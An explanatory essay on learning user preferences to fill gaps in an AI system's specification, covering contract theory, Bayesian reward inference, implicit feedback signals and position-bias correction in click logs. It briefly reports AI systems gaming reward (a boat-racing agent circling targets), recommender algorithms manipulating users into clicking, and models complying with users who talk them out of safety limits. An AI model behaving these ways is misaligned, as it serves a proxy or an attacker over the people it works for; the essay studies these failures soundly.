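# Learning preferences from observed user behaviour to complete the specification of an AI system

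## Gaps in a specification and the case for filling them from behaviour

Preference learning is a family of AI methods for working out what people want from evidence of what they prefer. Much of this evidence comes from ordinary use, as when people pick one item from a list and ignore the rest, buy something, rewrite a suggested sentence or cancel an order. A program then searches for the goals that would best explain those actions. Developers use these methods because nobody can write down in advance what a system should do in every situation it will meet, and users' behaviour may help fill the gaps.

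The specification is what designers write down. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) uses the word for the definitions of a system's environment, sensors, actuators, internal model and objective, so far as the system needs them to perform or learn a task. In an invented example, a travel assistant program books flights. Its environment is the airline ticket market. Its sensors are the feeds that bring in fares, timetables and the traveller's messages, and its actuators are the commands that hold, buy or cancel a ticket. Its model might forecast, for example, whether a fare will rise by Friday. For the objective, the designer has written only "find the cheapest flight".

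A program cannot act on that phrase until someone turns it into a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, higher for what people want more. The obvious reward for a flight is its negative fare, R(flight) = −fare. Suppose three flights would get a traveller to a meeting the following afternoon.

| Flight | Fare | Departs | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €90 | 10:00 | 19 hours, with a night in a transfer airport |
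| B | €110 | 06:00 | 3 hours, direct |
| C | €110 | 10:00 | 3 hours, direct |

The assistant books A. Most people would call that a mistake, since they would pay €20 more to avoid a night on an airport bench. If flight A sells out, B and C have the same fare and therefore the same reward, and the instruction gives no basis for deciding whether the traveller should get up at three in the morning. Each case is a specification gap, a situation for which the written specification gives a wrong answer (the night in the airport) or no answer (the tie). The wrong answer is harder to catch because the program counts the booking of flight A as a complete success, whereas it can detect a tie by comparing rewards.

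A fuller reward function might read

R(flight) = −fare − h × (hours of travel) − e × (1 if the flight leaves before 07:00, otherwise 0),

where h is what the traveller would pay to shorten the journey by an hour and e is what they would pay to avoid the early start. "Find the cheapest flight" amounts to setting both to zero. Under the longer formula C beats A whenever 16h is greater than 20, so any traveller who values an hour at more than €1.25 is badly served by the original instruction. Filling the gap then means finding h and e for this traveller, and also finding out which terms the formula still lacks.

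### Why nobody can close all the gaps in advance

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on the economics and law of contracts to argue that even a longer, more careful instruction would leave gaps. Like the designer of an AI system, an employer who delegates work relies on an agent to act in situations that the employer cannot foresee. The ideal remedy is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. The equivalent for a machine is a reward function with the right number for every state and action. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that a complete contingent contract is routinely impossible to write.

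Even a contract that looks complete has gaps. Suppose a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract's words cover neither case. An AI system's specification can have similar gaps. OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to score highly by circling a group of targets and never finished the race.

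Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts are incomplete with reasons reward functions are wrong. The table uses their pairs and adds the travel assistant in the last column.

| Why contracts are incomplete | The counterpart in reward design | In the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody thinks of every contingency | Side effects that the designer overlooked | Nobody pictured the night in the transfer airport |
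| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money | The designer thought of baggage fees and put them off |
| An enforcer cannot observe or verify some variables | No known technique can learn some rewards | "Not too tiring" has no column in the fare feed |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | Version one ranks by fare alone, and complaints shape version two |
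| The parties expect a third party to settle disputes | The designer expects a third party to complete the reward | An employer's travel office decides the odd cases |

They also list strategic behaviour, where the parallel is looser, since designers do not bargain with a machine over its reward.

The last two rows of the table differ from the rest because a designer may sensibly leave those gaps open until better information arrives. A designer with unlimited time and foresight would remove the gaps that come from oversight or cost. Learning from users after release can be seen as a planned way to fill the gaps left open, with users' behaviour playing the role that a court's judgment plays in a contract dispute. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification of rewards is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

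An employee has interests of her own and needs a contract to restrain them, while a machine has only the goal its designer gave it. The paper accepts this difference but argues that it is smaller than it looks. The machine pursues the goal in its stated reward function, and where that goal differs from what people value, the machine's actions diverge from human interests, much as an employee's actions diverge from her employer's interests.

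Contracts still work tolerably well because they have implied terms. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from earlier work on AI accidents, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function covers only boxes. A human worker with a contract that covers only boxes would walk round the vase, knowing that courts, customs and her own sense of shame would enforce the implied terms. Likewise, a human travel agent whose client asked for the cheapest flight would mention the nineteen hours before buying flight A.

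Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to norms and institutions as the main resource for completing a reward function, and conjecture that any robust solution will need them. They mention inference from human behaviour more briefly, as a technique developed in response to the limits on the rewards a designer can specify. Their comparison with contracts gives strong reason to expect gaps in a specification, but leaves open what should fill them.

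In *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) apply the contract comparison to language models and observe that these models absorb many signals about norms and values from their training text. A travel assistant built on one would probably avoid flight A without further instruction, because so much text describes people's dislike of airport benches. But it could not know whether this traveller minds a six o'clock start more than other travellers do.

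### Preferences, and two kinds of evidence about them

A preference, in the economist's sense, is a ranking of options by which the person would rather choose. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of *Human Compatible* (2019), attributes this sense to the book's author, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and contrasts it with a measure of happiness. A traveller may prefer the aisle seat without being any happier for it. A reward function R represents a person's preferences if R(x) is greater than R(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y.

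Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives a more demanding technical version: preferences "among lotteries over complete futures". A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a flight with a one-in-ten chance of cancellation. To compare it with a safer flight, one weights each outcome's reward by its probability and adds up the results. A *complete future* includes everything that follows from the choice, so flight A's includes the sleepless night and the poor showing at the meeting as well as the €90 fare. By this standard, even the longer formula for the travel assistant only roughly describes what the traveller cares about.

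Evidence about preferences can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback consists of judgements that a developer asks users or paid annotators to give, such as a star rating, a thumb up or down, or a verdict on which of two answers is better. The usual way of training language models on human feedback relies on explicit feedback. As Stańczak and colleagues describe it, the model produces two outputs for the same prompt, a human evaluator picks one, and a reward function is fitted to many such picks. Implicit feedback consists of actions that people take for their own purposes, such as clicks, purchases and edits. If a travel assistant asks "How suitable was this flight, from one to five?", the traveller's reply is explicit feedback, whereas cancelling flight A and booking flight C just to get a better flight is implicit feedback.

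### The claim that behaviour should lead, and whose claim it is

Value alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that learn what people value and act on it. Dobbe and colleagues write that this research agenda treats preference learning as "the most salient form of design feedback for filling the gaps in system specification". They define preference learning as systematically observing what users do and choose in order to learn an underlying reward function. They connect value alignment with the literature on existential risk, the risk that an AI system does irreparable harm to human civilisation.

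The wording is theirs, and they are critics of the agenda, who go on to object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe and sometimes improper to watch. They were not distant critics. Gilbert worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as Hadfield-Menell did. For the agenda's own statement of its case they turn to three principles from *Human Compatible*, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

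1. A machine should have no objective except to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell means these to guide the people who design machines, and he takes "behaviour" broadly. In *If We Succeed* he counts choices, inaction, commands, requests, guidance, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Nearly everything around the travel assistant qualifies. The traveller books C (a choice), lets a reserved seat on B lapse (inaction) and allows the program to read her calendar (a permission). The calendar, with nothing in it before ten, is an artifact. The instruction "find the cheapest flight" is also behaviour, because it is a command.

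With behaviour defined this broadly, Russell's third principle lends some support to the claim that Dobbe and colleagues report, but does not entail it. If behaviour includes everything people say, write and build, then calling it the ultimate source of information about their preferences is close to saying that the information has to come from people. Someone could accept that and still think that a designer should interview travellers before logging any clicks. The claim about salience is narrower and easier to dispute, since it ranks observing users above other ways of finding out what a specification lacks.

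The claim also does not represent AI research in general. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021), which Gilbert also co-wrote, compares three subfields and places value alignment and inference of rewards from behaviour within one of them, AI Safety. Researchers in the second, fair machine learning, mostly start from a criterion, such as equal error rates across groups, and alter the data or the model until it holds. Their choice of criterion is a normative judgement that they make openly. The third, human-in-the-loop autonomy, covers robots and vehicles that work around people. Its engineers model human behaviour closely, but mainly to predict it. For example, a self-driving car changing lanes needs a forecast of what the next driver will do, and a safe fallback if the forecast fails.

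Dobbe and colleagues offer a similar classification but divide it differently. They group preference learning with two other kinds of feedback that other schools of thought favour, which are outright refusal of a system and evidence on whether its outcomes are equitable. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) named Russell's team at Berkeley and like-minded groups at Stanford, the University of Texas and elsewhere as pursuing the agenda.

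### The reasons for relying on behaviour

Russell argues at length for two of the reasons, that hand-written objectives fail and that uncertainty about preferences can be handled mathematically. Two more are implicit in the practice of learning from users, that behaviour is plentiful and that people give something up when they act, but his essay does not rely on them.

Russell uses the term "standard model" for the practice of fixing an objective and having a machine optimise it. He accepts this approach for Go, where the rules define winning. In the real world, he argues, we have very little chance of stating human objectives completely and correctly, and a misstated objective does more damage as the machine becomes more capable.

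*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) uses an earlier remark by Russell to explain why a gap in a specification becomes more harmful as the optimiser's search improves. Suppose the world has n variables and the objective depends on only k of them. An optimiser will often push the other variables to extreme values, because this doesn't worsen the objective and can usually improve it slightly. For a travel assistant whose objective is only to minimise the fare, k is one. If it can choose from only three flights, the worst result is a bad night. If it can also combine separate tickets, night buses and ferries into ten thousand itineraries, the cheapest is very likely to be one that no reasonable person would take.

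Adding rules to fix individual failures does little to help. If the designers forbid overnight stops, the program picks the cheapest remaining itinerary, which might have a layover that ends at 11:55 p.m. Soares makes this point about superintelligent machines, where the stakes are far higher, but the same problem can arise in any program that searches for the best option under an objective that omits something the user cares about.

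Soares responds with an analogy to vision. Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out cats in a video, yet programs learn to recognise cats from examples, so perhaps programs could learn objectives too. This argument supports learning the objective from some kind of data, but the case for using user behaviour in particular needs further reasons. Soares himself begins with labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, which paid annotators could supply.

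**Uncertainty about preferences has a mathematics.** In the 1980s, Russell recounts, AI researchers accepted that a program cannot be sure of the state of the world or of the effects of its actions, and they adopted probability theory to cope. They went on assuming that it knows its objective exactly, even in tasks such as recommending medical treatment, where patients, families, doctors and insurers want different things and nobody knows at the outset what those are. His proposal extends the probabilities to the objective. The machine starts with a prior distribution over possible reward functions and revises it by Bayes' rule as people act:

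P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function).

For the travel assistant, suppose the traveller's time is equally likely to be worth €1 or €10 an hour, and ignore early starts. At €1 an hour, flight A costs her 90 + 19 = €109 including her time and flight C costs 110 + 3 = €113, so she prefers A. At €10 an hour, the totals are €280 and €140, so she prefers C. Suppose also that nine times in ten she books the flight she prefers. When she books C, the probability that her time is worth €10 an hour rises from 0.5 to (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. If she makes the same choice on a second, independent trip, it rises to about 0.99. Both results depend on the nine-in-ten figure, which is an assumption about how people choose.

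Russell accepts that an assistant can average over its uncertainty about a user's preferences when no further evidence can arrive. Before the traveller has booked anything, her hour is worth €5.50 on average. At that rate C beats A, so the assistant could book C as if €5.50 were the known value. When evidence can arrive, averaging ignores the value of that evidence. There is an even chance that the traveller is thrifty and would be €4 better off with A, so finding out before booking is worth €2 on average. A program with a fixed objective of €5.50 an hour would book C whatever it found out. Russell formalises this idea as the assistance game, in which human and machine both pursue the human's reward but only the human knows what it is.

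This calculation uses behaviour as evidence about the reward function, never as the thing to maximise. Russell sharply criticises social-media algorithms that maximise the rate of clicks, and argues that they learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. He sees them as an instance of the standard model, with clicks as the fixed objective.

**Behaviour is plentiful and cheap to record.** The travel service can log whether each search ends in a booking without asking the user anything, for little more than the cost of storage. Asking people for judgements costs more, and Stańczak and colleagues list high annotation costs among the obstacles to capturing human values in a reward function. Implicit feedback also comes from the situations in which people actually use the system, including ones that no designer would have thought to put in a questionnaire. Specification gaps tend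 to be in those unanticipated situations. However, even a service with a million customers and a great many bookings may get only about three a year from any one customer, which is little evidence for estimating that person's h and e.

**Actions take the user's money or time.** A traveller who pays €20 more for flight C than for flight A to save sixteen hours gives some reason to think that an hour is worth at least €1.25 to her. Anyone can say in a survey that comfort matters more to them than money, but a careless or insincere purchase hurts the buyer, so a purchase tends to carry information that such a statement lacks. A click on flight A is much weaker evidence, because it takes only a second and may mean only that the traveller was curious why the journey takes nineteen hours.

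## Choosing which user actions to count as evidence

The log for a single trip with the travel assistant may hold dozens of actions, such as scrolling, a look at flight A's details, a second search, a booking, and a cancellation the next morning. The designer has to decide which of them to pass to the program that estimates the traveller's preferences. An action is evidence about her preferences only to the extent that its probability depends on them. In the earlier calculation, she was nine times as likely to book flight C if her time was worth €10 an hour as if it was worth €1. This factor of nine is the *likelihood ratio*, and a single booking multiplies the odds in favour of €10 by it. Suppose she is curious about flight C either way, and opens its details six times in ten if her time is worth €10 an hour and five times in ten if it is worth €1. The ratio is then only 1.2, so it would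 take about twelve independent clicks to shift the odds as far as one booking does, and twelve clicks in one evening are unlikely to be independent.

Weak signals can still be useful if there are enough of them, and their number varies from product to product. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports slightly less than one click per query in a laboratory study of Google searches. Chatbot users have few links to click, and *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumb up or down. But users do react to chatbots in words. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that about 30% of a hand-labelled sample of 300 conversations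 contained a comment on the model's answers or a repeat of the request.

In the table below, the entries on frequency and delay that name no source follow from how booking and browsing work, not from measurements.

| Action | What it may indicate | What else could cause it | How common | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | This flight looked better than those above it | A high position, curiosity, a misleading summary | 0.8 to 0.9 per query (Joachims and colleagues) | Seconds |
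| Skip | The flight looked worse than one lower down | The traveller never saw it | Wherever users choose from a list | Seconds |
| Viewing time | Interest | A confusing page, slow reading, a phone call | Every page view | Seconds to minutes |
| Purchase | The flight was worth its fare | Nothing better on sale, an employer's travel rules | Usually one per trip | Minutes to weeks after the first search |
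| Return or cancellation | Regret | Illness, a meeting that moved | Only after a purchase, and only if the terms allow it | Hours to months |
| Accepted suggestion | The suggestion suited her | Haste, or the effort of changing it | Only when the program suggests something | Seconds |
| Edit | What was wrong and what she wanted instead | New information, a factual slip | Only where she can change the output | Seconds to minutes |
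| Repeated request | The first answer missed the point | A vague first request, a check for new fares | 37 of 101 feedback cases (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | The next message |
| Follow-up message | Satisfaction, or a particular fault | Politeness, a new task | Feedback in about 30% of conversations (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | The next message |

Two actions together often rule out explanations that either action alone would leave open. If the traveller cancels flight A and never rebooks, the trip probably fell through, but if she books flight C for the same afternoon, her plans have not changed and she more likely cancelled because she disliked A. A designer who logs cancellations but not the bookings that follow cannot tell these cases apart.

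### Clicks and skips in web search

In *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used eye-tracking to study how people decide which search results to click. They concluded that clicks are informative but biased, and more reliable for comparing results than for judging a single result. Their 2007 article extends this work.

In the study's first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions, and 29 of them produced usable eye-tracking data. In the second phase, with 22 more students, a proxy server secretly controlled the order of the results. One group saw Google's original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

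The students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked the first far more, partly because they trusted the ranking. In the swapped group, when the judges rated the second result better than the first, ten searches led to a click on only the first result and seven to a click on only the second. Students also accepted less relevant results when the page offered worse ones. The results they clicked had an average relevance rank of 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed pages, where 1 is best. A click is therefore evidence of a result's quality only relative to the other results on the page and their positions.

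Joachims and colleagues proposed treating each click as a comparison. Under their rule, *Click > Skip Above*, a clicked result is preferred to every unclicked result above it. If a traveller clicks the first, third and fifth flights in a list, the rule yields three preferences: third over second, fifth over second and fifth over fourth. It yields none from the click on the first flight, where trust in the ranking has the most influence. The eye-tracking data support the assumption that people have seen the results they skip. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 82.6% of the time, but they had looked at the result just below a click only about half the time.

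These comparisons matched the judges' preferences in 80.8% of cases in the first phase. Guessing would give 50%, and a sensible ceiling is 89.5%, the rate at which two judges agreed with each other. Using only the last click on a page raised the figure to 83.1%. Treating later clicks as better than earlier ones lowered it to 67.2%, and to below 50% on reversed pages, though that last result comes from few cases.

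*Click > No-Click Next*, a rule that prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one directly below it, scored 84.1% in the first phase. That score is misleading because Google had already put better results higher, so a student who always clicked the top link would have scored 62.4%. On reversed pages, where the ranking gave no such help, the rule scored 70.0%.

Rephrased queries were strong evidence. About 40% of queries in the second phase drew no click. When a student rephrased such a query and then clicked a result, the team counted that result as better than the top two from the abandoned search, and the judges agreed in 84.2% of cases. For the travel assistant, a search that ends without a click and leads to a narrower one may be stronger evidence than several clicks.

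All these figures concern the summaries on the results page. When judges rated the pages themselves, *Click > Skip Above* agreed with them 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time, so clicks partly reflect how appealing a page's summary is. The questions also had right answers, which gave students and judges a common standard. Whether a six o'clock departure is worth taking to save €20 depends on the traveller, and a rule that recovers shared judgements of relevance may do worse at recovering personal judgements like this.

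### Viewing time, mouse movements and gaze

The evidence on reading time was mixed when Joachims and colleagues reviewed it. Reading time tracked interest in news stories, but in a study of search it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate relevance. Chang and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots, using finer measurements. Their dataset, IFLLM, covers 1,336 multi-turn question-and-answer tasks by 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers chose an unfamiliar topic, asked at least three questions about it, and rated the answers. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking.

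The team then trained reward models on 695 comparisons to predict which of two side-by-side answers a worker preferred. A language model that read only the question and the answers was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. That baseline is low partly because the answers came from strong models and the workers knew little about the topics, so there were few obvious errors to guide their choices. A *random forest*, a classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 64% using features from the mouse and gaze records. People who like an answer tend to read it to the end, which requires scrolling with the mouse when the answer is long.

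The gain is probably smaller than nine points. The researchers picked the forest's 50 features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested it on. With every feature left in, its accuracy was 60.7%. The two headline figures also come from different kinds of model. When the text-only language model received the same selected features, its accuracy rose from 55% to 59%. Some features also cover the whole session, including the time when the worker was entering the rating that the model had to predict.

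Better prediction did not always lead to better chatbots either. Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and a larger model scored the answers from 1 to 10. Preferences from the text-only reward model raised scores by 0.12. Preferences from a forest that used mouse but not gaze data raised them by 0.35, while those from the more accurate forest that used both raised them by only 0.19. A reward model that relies on mouse or gaze data also cannot score an answer until somebody has read it, so each new round of training needs new readers.

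### Edits and follow-up messages

An edit seems to be richer evidence than a click because it contains the user's own version of what the program should have produced, but the size of an edit is less informative than its content. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) examined a writing-assistant test that scores a program by *edit distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Programs were given varying shares of a user's true preferences, and the share a program had correlated only weakly (below 0.5) with how little editing its drafts needed. Two drafts written to the same preferences can differ greatly in wording. GPT-4o simulated the users, so the result is better evidence about edit distance than about real writers.

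Follow-up messages are the most common written reactions to chatbots. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sorted them into five types: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and praise. Only 9 of the 101 cases they labelled by hand were praise. Users have more reason to send a correction than praise, because a correction may get them a better answer.

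Finding such messages automatically is harder. Their language-model extractor flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled sample, of which 58 were right (a precision of 0.43), and it found 58% of the real cases (a recall of 0.58). It extracted about 174,000 examples from a million conversations. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 8,400 answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred the result to the original model in 78% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of that gain had little to do with praise.

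Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, but also found that training on it could do harm. Praise was part of the problem because, in one of their two collections of conversations, many praised answers went to users who were trying to talk a model out of its safety limits and thanked it for complying. A program that rewards whatever users praise would learn to comply with such attempts more often.

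Complaints seemed more promising, because they describe what went wrong. The team had a stronger model rewrite 20,000 answers that users had criticised, either from the original request alone or with the complaint as well, and trained smaller models on the rewrites. In one typical comparison, including the complaints raised the Vicuna model's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, whose tasks are longer and harder, it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below Vicuna's original 26.0. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, feedback that improves a model's answers to underspecified requests can worsen its answers to well-specified ones.

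In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the scoring was at fault for the earlier poor training results. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to repair them, with or without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the comment and 86.3% without. When only the version with the comment was right, a language-model judge preferred it 54.6% of the time, and the team found that such judges tend to favour changes of style. Comments appeared to help more on real conversations, where they raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89%. But a language model decided what counted as fixed in those conversations, and its verdicts agreed poorly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The results on planted errors are good evidence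 that comments contain information models lack. The team did not train any models, so it remains unknown whether better scoring would improve the training results.

In the same paper, only 47.9% of the real feedback cases applied to everyone who might ask the same question. The researchers dropped the rest as personal, such as one in which a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. But a travel assistant trying to learn e, how much one particular traveller minds an early start, should keep personal messages such as "nothing before seven, please".

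### Keeping or dropping a signal

A designer can start by listing what besides the user's preferences could produce each action, then checking whether the logged data is enough to distinguish those causes. Cancellations can count as evidence if the service also records rebookings. Viewing time probably can't, because the traveller may be away while the browser tab is open.

The designer should test the remaining signals against explicit judgements from a sample of users. Where people judge by a common standard, the rate at which two people agree gives a ceiling for the signal's accuracy. For personal tastes, a better ceiling is how often the same user gives the same answer twice. The floor should be the accuracy of a trivial rule, such as the 62.4% for blind clicking or the 75% for random chats, because 50% is often too easy to beat. The designer should also check whether the signal adds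 anything to the data the service already has, and set aside the test cases before choosing features.

Choosing signals only for their speed is risky. Clicks arrive in seconds and cancellations weeks later, so a program that learns only from fast signals will have adjusted itself many times before users show any regret. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that people benefit from a recommender over long use, not from a single item. Slow signals may be too sparse to train on but still be useful for checking what the program learned from fast ones.

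One action rarely justifies a lasting conclusion about a person. A traveller who once paid extra for a late departure may have had a dinner the night before, though three late departures in a row are harder to explain that way. The PREDICT method tests each inferred preference against other examples of the same user's work and discards it if they do not support it.

Finally, users may not want the service to record their actions. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse and eye movements without consent. In their data, adding webcam data to the mouse record raised prediction accuracy only from 62.7% to 64.2%, and the chatbots trained with the webcam data improved less than those trained without it. Judging by these results, a designer could leave the webcam off and lose very little.

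## Correcting for what users were shown

A click log records what travellers chose from the lists the assistant showed them. Nobody clicks a flight they did not see, and the assistant decided which flights were easy to see. Suppose it sorts by fare, and on one route a 06:00 flight is the cheapest and comes first, while a 10:00 flight that costs a little more comes third. Over 1,000 displays of this list, the early flight gets 240 clicks and the later one 120. A program that learns from raw counts would infer that travellers like the early flight twice as much, and that e, the amount they would pay to avoid an early start, is small.

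The usual correction begins with a model of how clicks arise. The *position-based click model* treats a click as two events in a row:

P(click) = P(examined) × P(clicked if examined).

The first factor depends only on the flight's place in the list, and the second depends only on the flight and the traveller. Suppose 80% of travellers look at the first flight in the list and 30% look at the third.

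| Flight | Place | Clicks per 1,000 displays | Examination rate | Click rate if examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 1 | 240 | 0.8 | 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30 |
| 10:00 | 3 | 120 | 0.3 | 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.40 |

The later flight gets more clicks per traveller who looks at it than the early flight does, so their order reverses. The early flight led in raw clicks because of *position bias*, the effect of an item's place on how many clicks it gets.

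The model is a simplification. The Cornell eye-tracking study found that people also click the top result because they trust the ranking. This trust affects the second factor, which the model assumes is independent of place. If trust multiplies the click rate of every flight in first place by the same factor, the designer can include it in the examination rate and the correction still works. If it mainly adds clicks to poor flights, the corrected rates will be wrong.

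### Inverse propensity weighting

Dividing click rates in this way requires many displays of the same list, and few travel searches repeat exactly. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) instead corrects each click separately. The *propensity* of a click is the probability that the user examined the result. Inverse propensity weighting counts each click as 1/propensity clicks, so a click in first place counts as 1.25 and a click in third place as 3.33.

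The method estimates how good a new ranking would be from clicks on an old one. Joachims and colleagues score a ranking by adding up the ranks of the relevant results, so a lower score is better. Their estimate of the score is

Σ over clicked results of (rank in the new ranking) / (examination rate of the place where the user saw the result).

Keeping the two flights in their present order scores (240 × 1)/0.8 + (120 × 3)/0.3 = 1,500. Swapping them lowers the score to (240 × 3)/0.8 + (120 × 1)/0.3 = 1,300, which is an improvement. Without the weights, the present order would score 600 and the swapped order 840, so the program would leave the early flight on top.

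The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that it is right on average. We assume for now that users click every relevant result they examine. If a relevant result is in a place with examination rate p, the user clicks it with probability p, which adds rank/p to the total. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is p × rank/p = rank, the same as if the designer had known every user's judgement. The argument fails if p is zero for some relevant result, because no weight can recover what travellers think of a flight the assistant never displays.

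Joachims and colleagues prove that if users sometimes click irrelevant results, but click relevant ones more often, the stray clicks shift the estimated scores but the best ranking still scores best on average.

Small examination rates are a bigger problem. Suppose only 2% of travellers look at place 20, and 40% of those who look at the flight there click it. We would expect about eight clicks per 1,000 displays, but chance could easily make that five or eleven, which would put the corrected rate at 0.25 or 0.55. In third place, chance might turn an expected 120 clicks into 110 or 130, and the corrected rate would stay between 0.37 and 0.43. A common remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum for the examination rates used in the correction. With a minimum of 0.1, no click counts as more than ten clicks. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

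Joachims and colleagues tested these trade-offs on simulated clicks, using search results that people had already judged for relevance. With little data, a learner that ignored position bias did better than the weighted learner, and clipping helped the latter. Overestimating small examination rates was tolerable, but underestimating them could do harm because a few clicks would then count for far too much.

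### Estimating the examination rates

A designer can measure how a result's place affects its clicks by moving the result. If the assistant shows the 06:00 flight in third place for a random share of searches, the flight should get about 90 clicks per 1,000 displays instead of 240. Because the flight is the same, the ratio 90/240 = 0.375 must come from the places, and it equals 0.3/0.8. This ratio is enough to order the flights. Setting the first place's rate to 1 and the third's to 0.375 gives corrected click rates of 0.24 and 0.32, which put the flights in the same order as before.

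Joachims and colleagues tried this on a working search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21. They found that users examined the least-examined position about 0.12 times as often as the first. They then trained one ranker with the weights and one without, using 21 days of clicks from ordinary rankings. They compared rankers by *interleaving*, which merges two rankings into one list and counts which ranking's results get more clicks. The weighted ranker won 87 queries and lost 48 against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, and won 95 and lost 60 against the unweighted ranker, with many ties in both comparisons.

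The swaps make some lists slightly worse, so a company may want to avoid them, but some results have to change position. Suppose the 06:00 flight always comes first and the 10:00 flight always third. The log might then fit examination rates of 0.8 and 0.3 with click rates of 0.30 and 0.40, which would make the later flight better. It would fit examination rates of 0.4 and 0.3 with click rates of 0.60 and 0.40 equally well, which would make the earlier flight better. Collecting more clicks with the flights in the same positions would not show which explanation is right.

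Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out how much items must move between positions for *two-tower models*, which Airbnb, YouTube and Yandex have used. One neural network scores the item, another scores its position, and the two scores together predict the click. After training, the service ranks with the first network alone. Two positions are linked if the same item has appeared in both for the same query, and the model can separate position from relevance if chains of links connect all the positions. Similar items can stand in for identical ones. An early €110 flight may come first on Monday, and a similar one may come third on Tuesday when a rival cuts its fares. A service that has never run an experiment may therefore already have the comparisons it needs in its log, provided similar flights appeal to travellers about equally.

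### Whether the correction improves rankings

The largest public test was less encouraging than the live experiment. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a dataset of 1.2 billion search sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu. An earlier comparison by the dataset's creators had found that correcting for position bias brought almost no benefit. But that comparison took its position-bias figures from a software library instead of from Baidu's own clicks, and a random ordering of the results scored higher than every method in it.

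Hager and colleagues cleaned a sample of the data and estimated the examination rates by several methods, which broadly agreed that users concentrated heavily on the top results. The corrections reliably improved predictions of users' clicks, but not rankings as judged by expert annotators, where the choice of training objective and input features made much more difference.

The two findings are compatible, because interleaving counts clicks and the Baidu test used experts' labels. Experts may misjudge what searchers wanted, and only 12.7% of the queries they labelled occurred in the training sample. The corrected models may also have learned to predict what attracts clicks without learning what is useful. For the travel assistant, better click prediction after a correction is evidence that the correction describes browsing well. Whether travellers then get better flights needs a separate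 check, for example against rebookings.

### Why a missing action is not a rejection

The early flight went unclicked in 760 of its 1,000 displays and the later flight in 880. According to the click model, the traveller never looked at the early flight in 200 of those 760 displays, and looked but passed it over in the other 560. She never looked at the later flight in 700 of its 880 unclicked displays, and passed it over in 180. A missing click is therefore a rejection about 74% of the time for the early flight and about 20% of the time for the later one. A program that counts every missing click as a rejection lowers the later flight's score mostly because of its place in the list.

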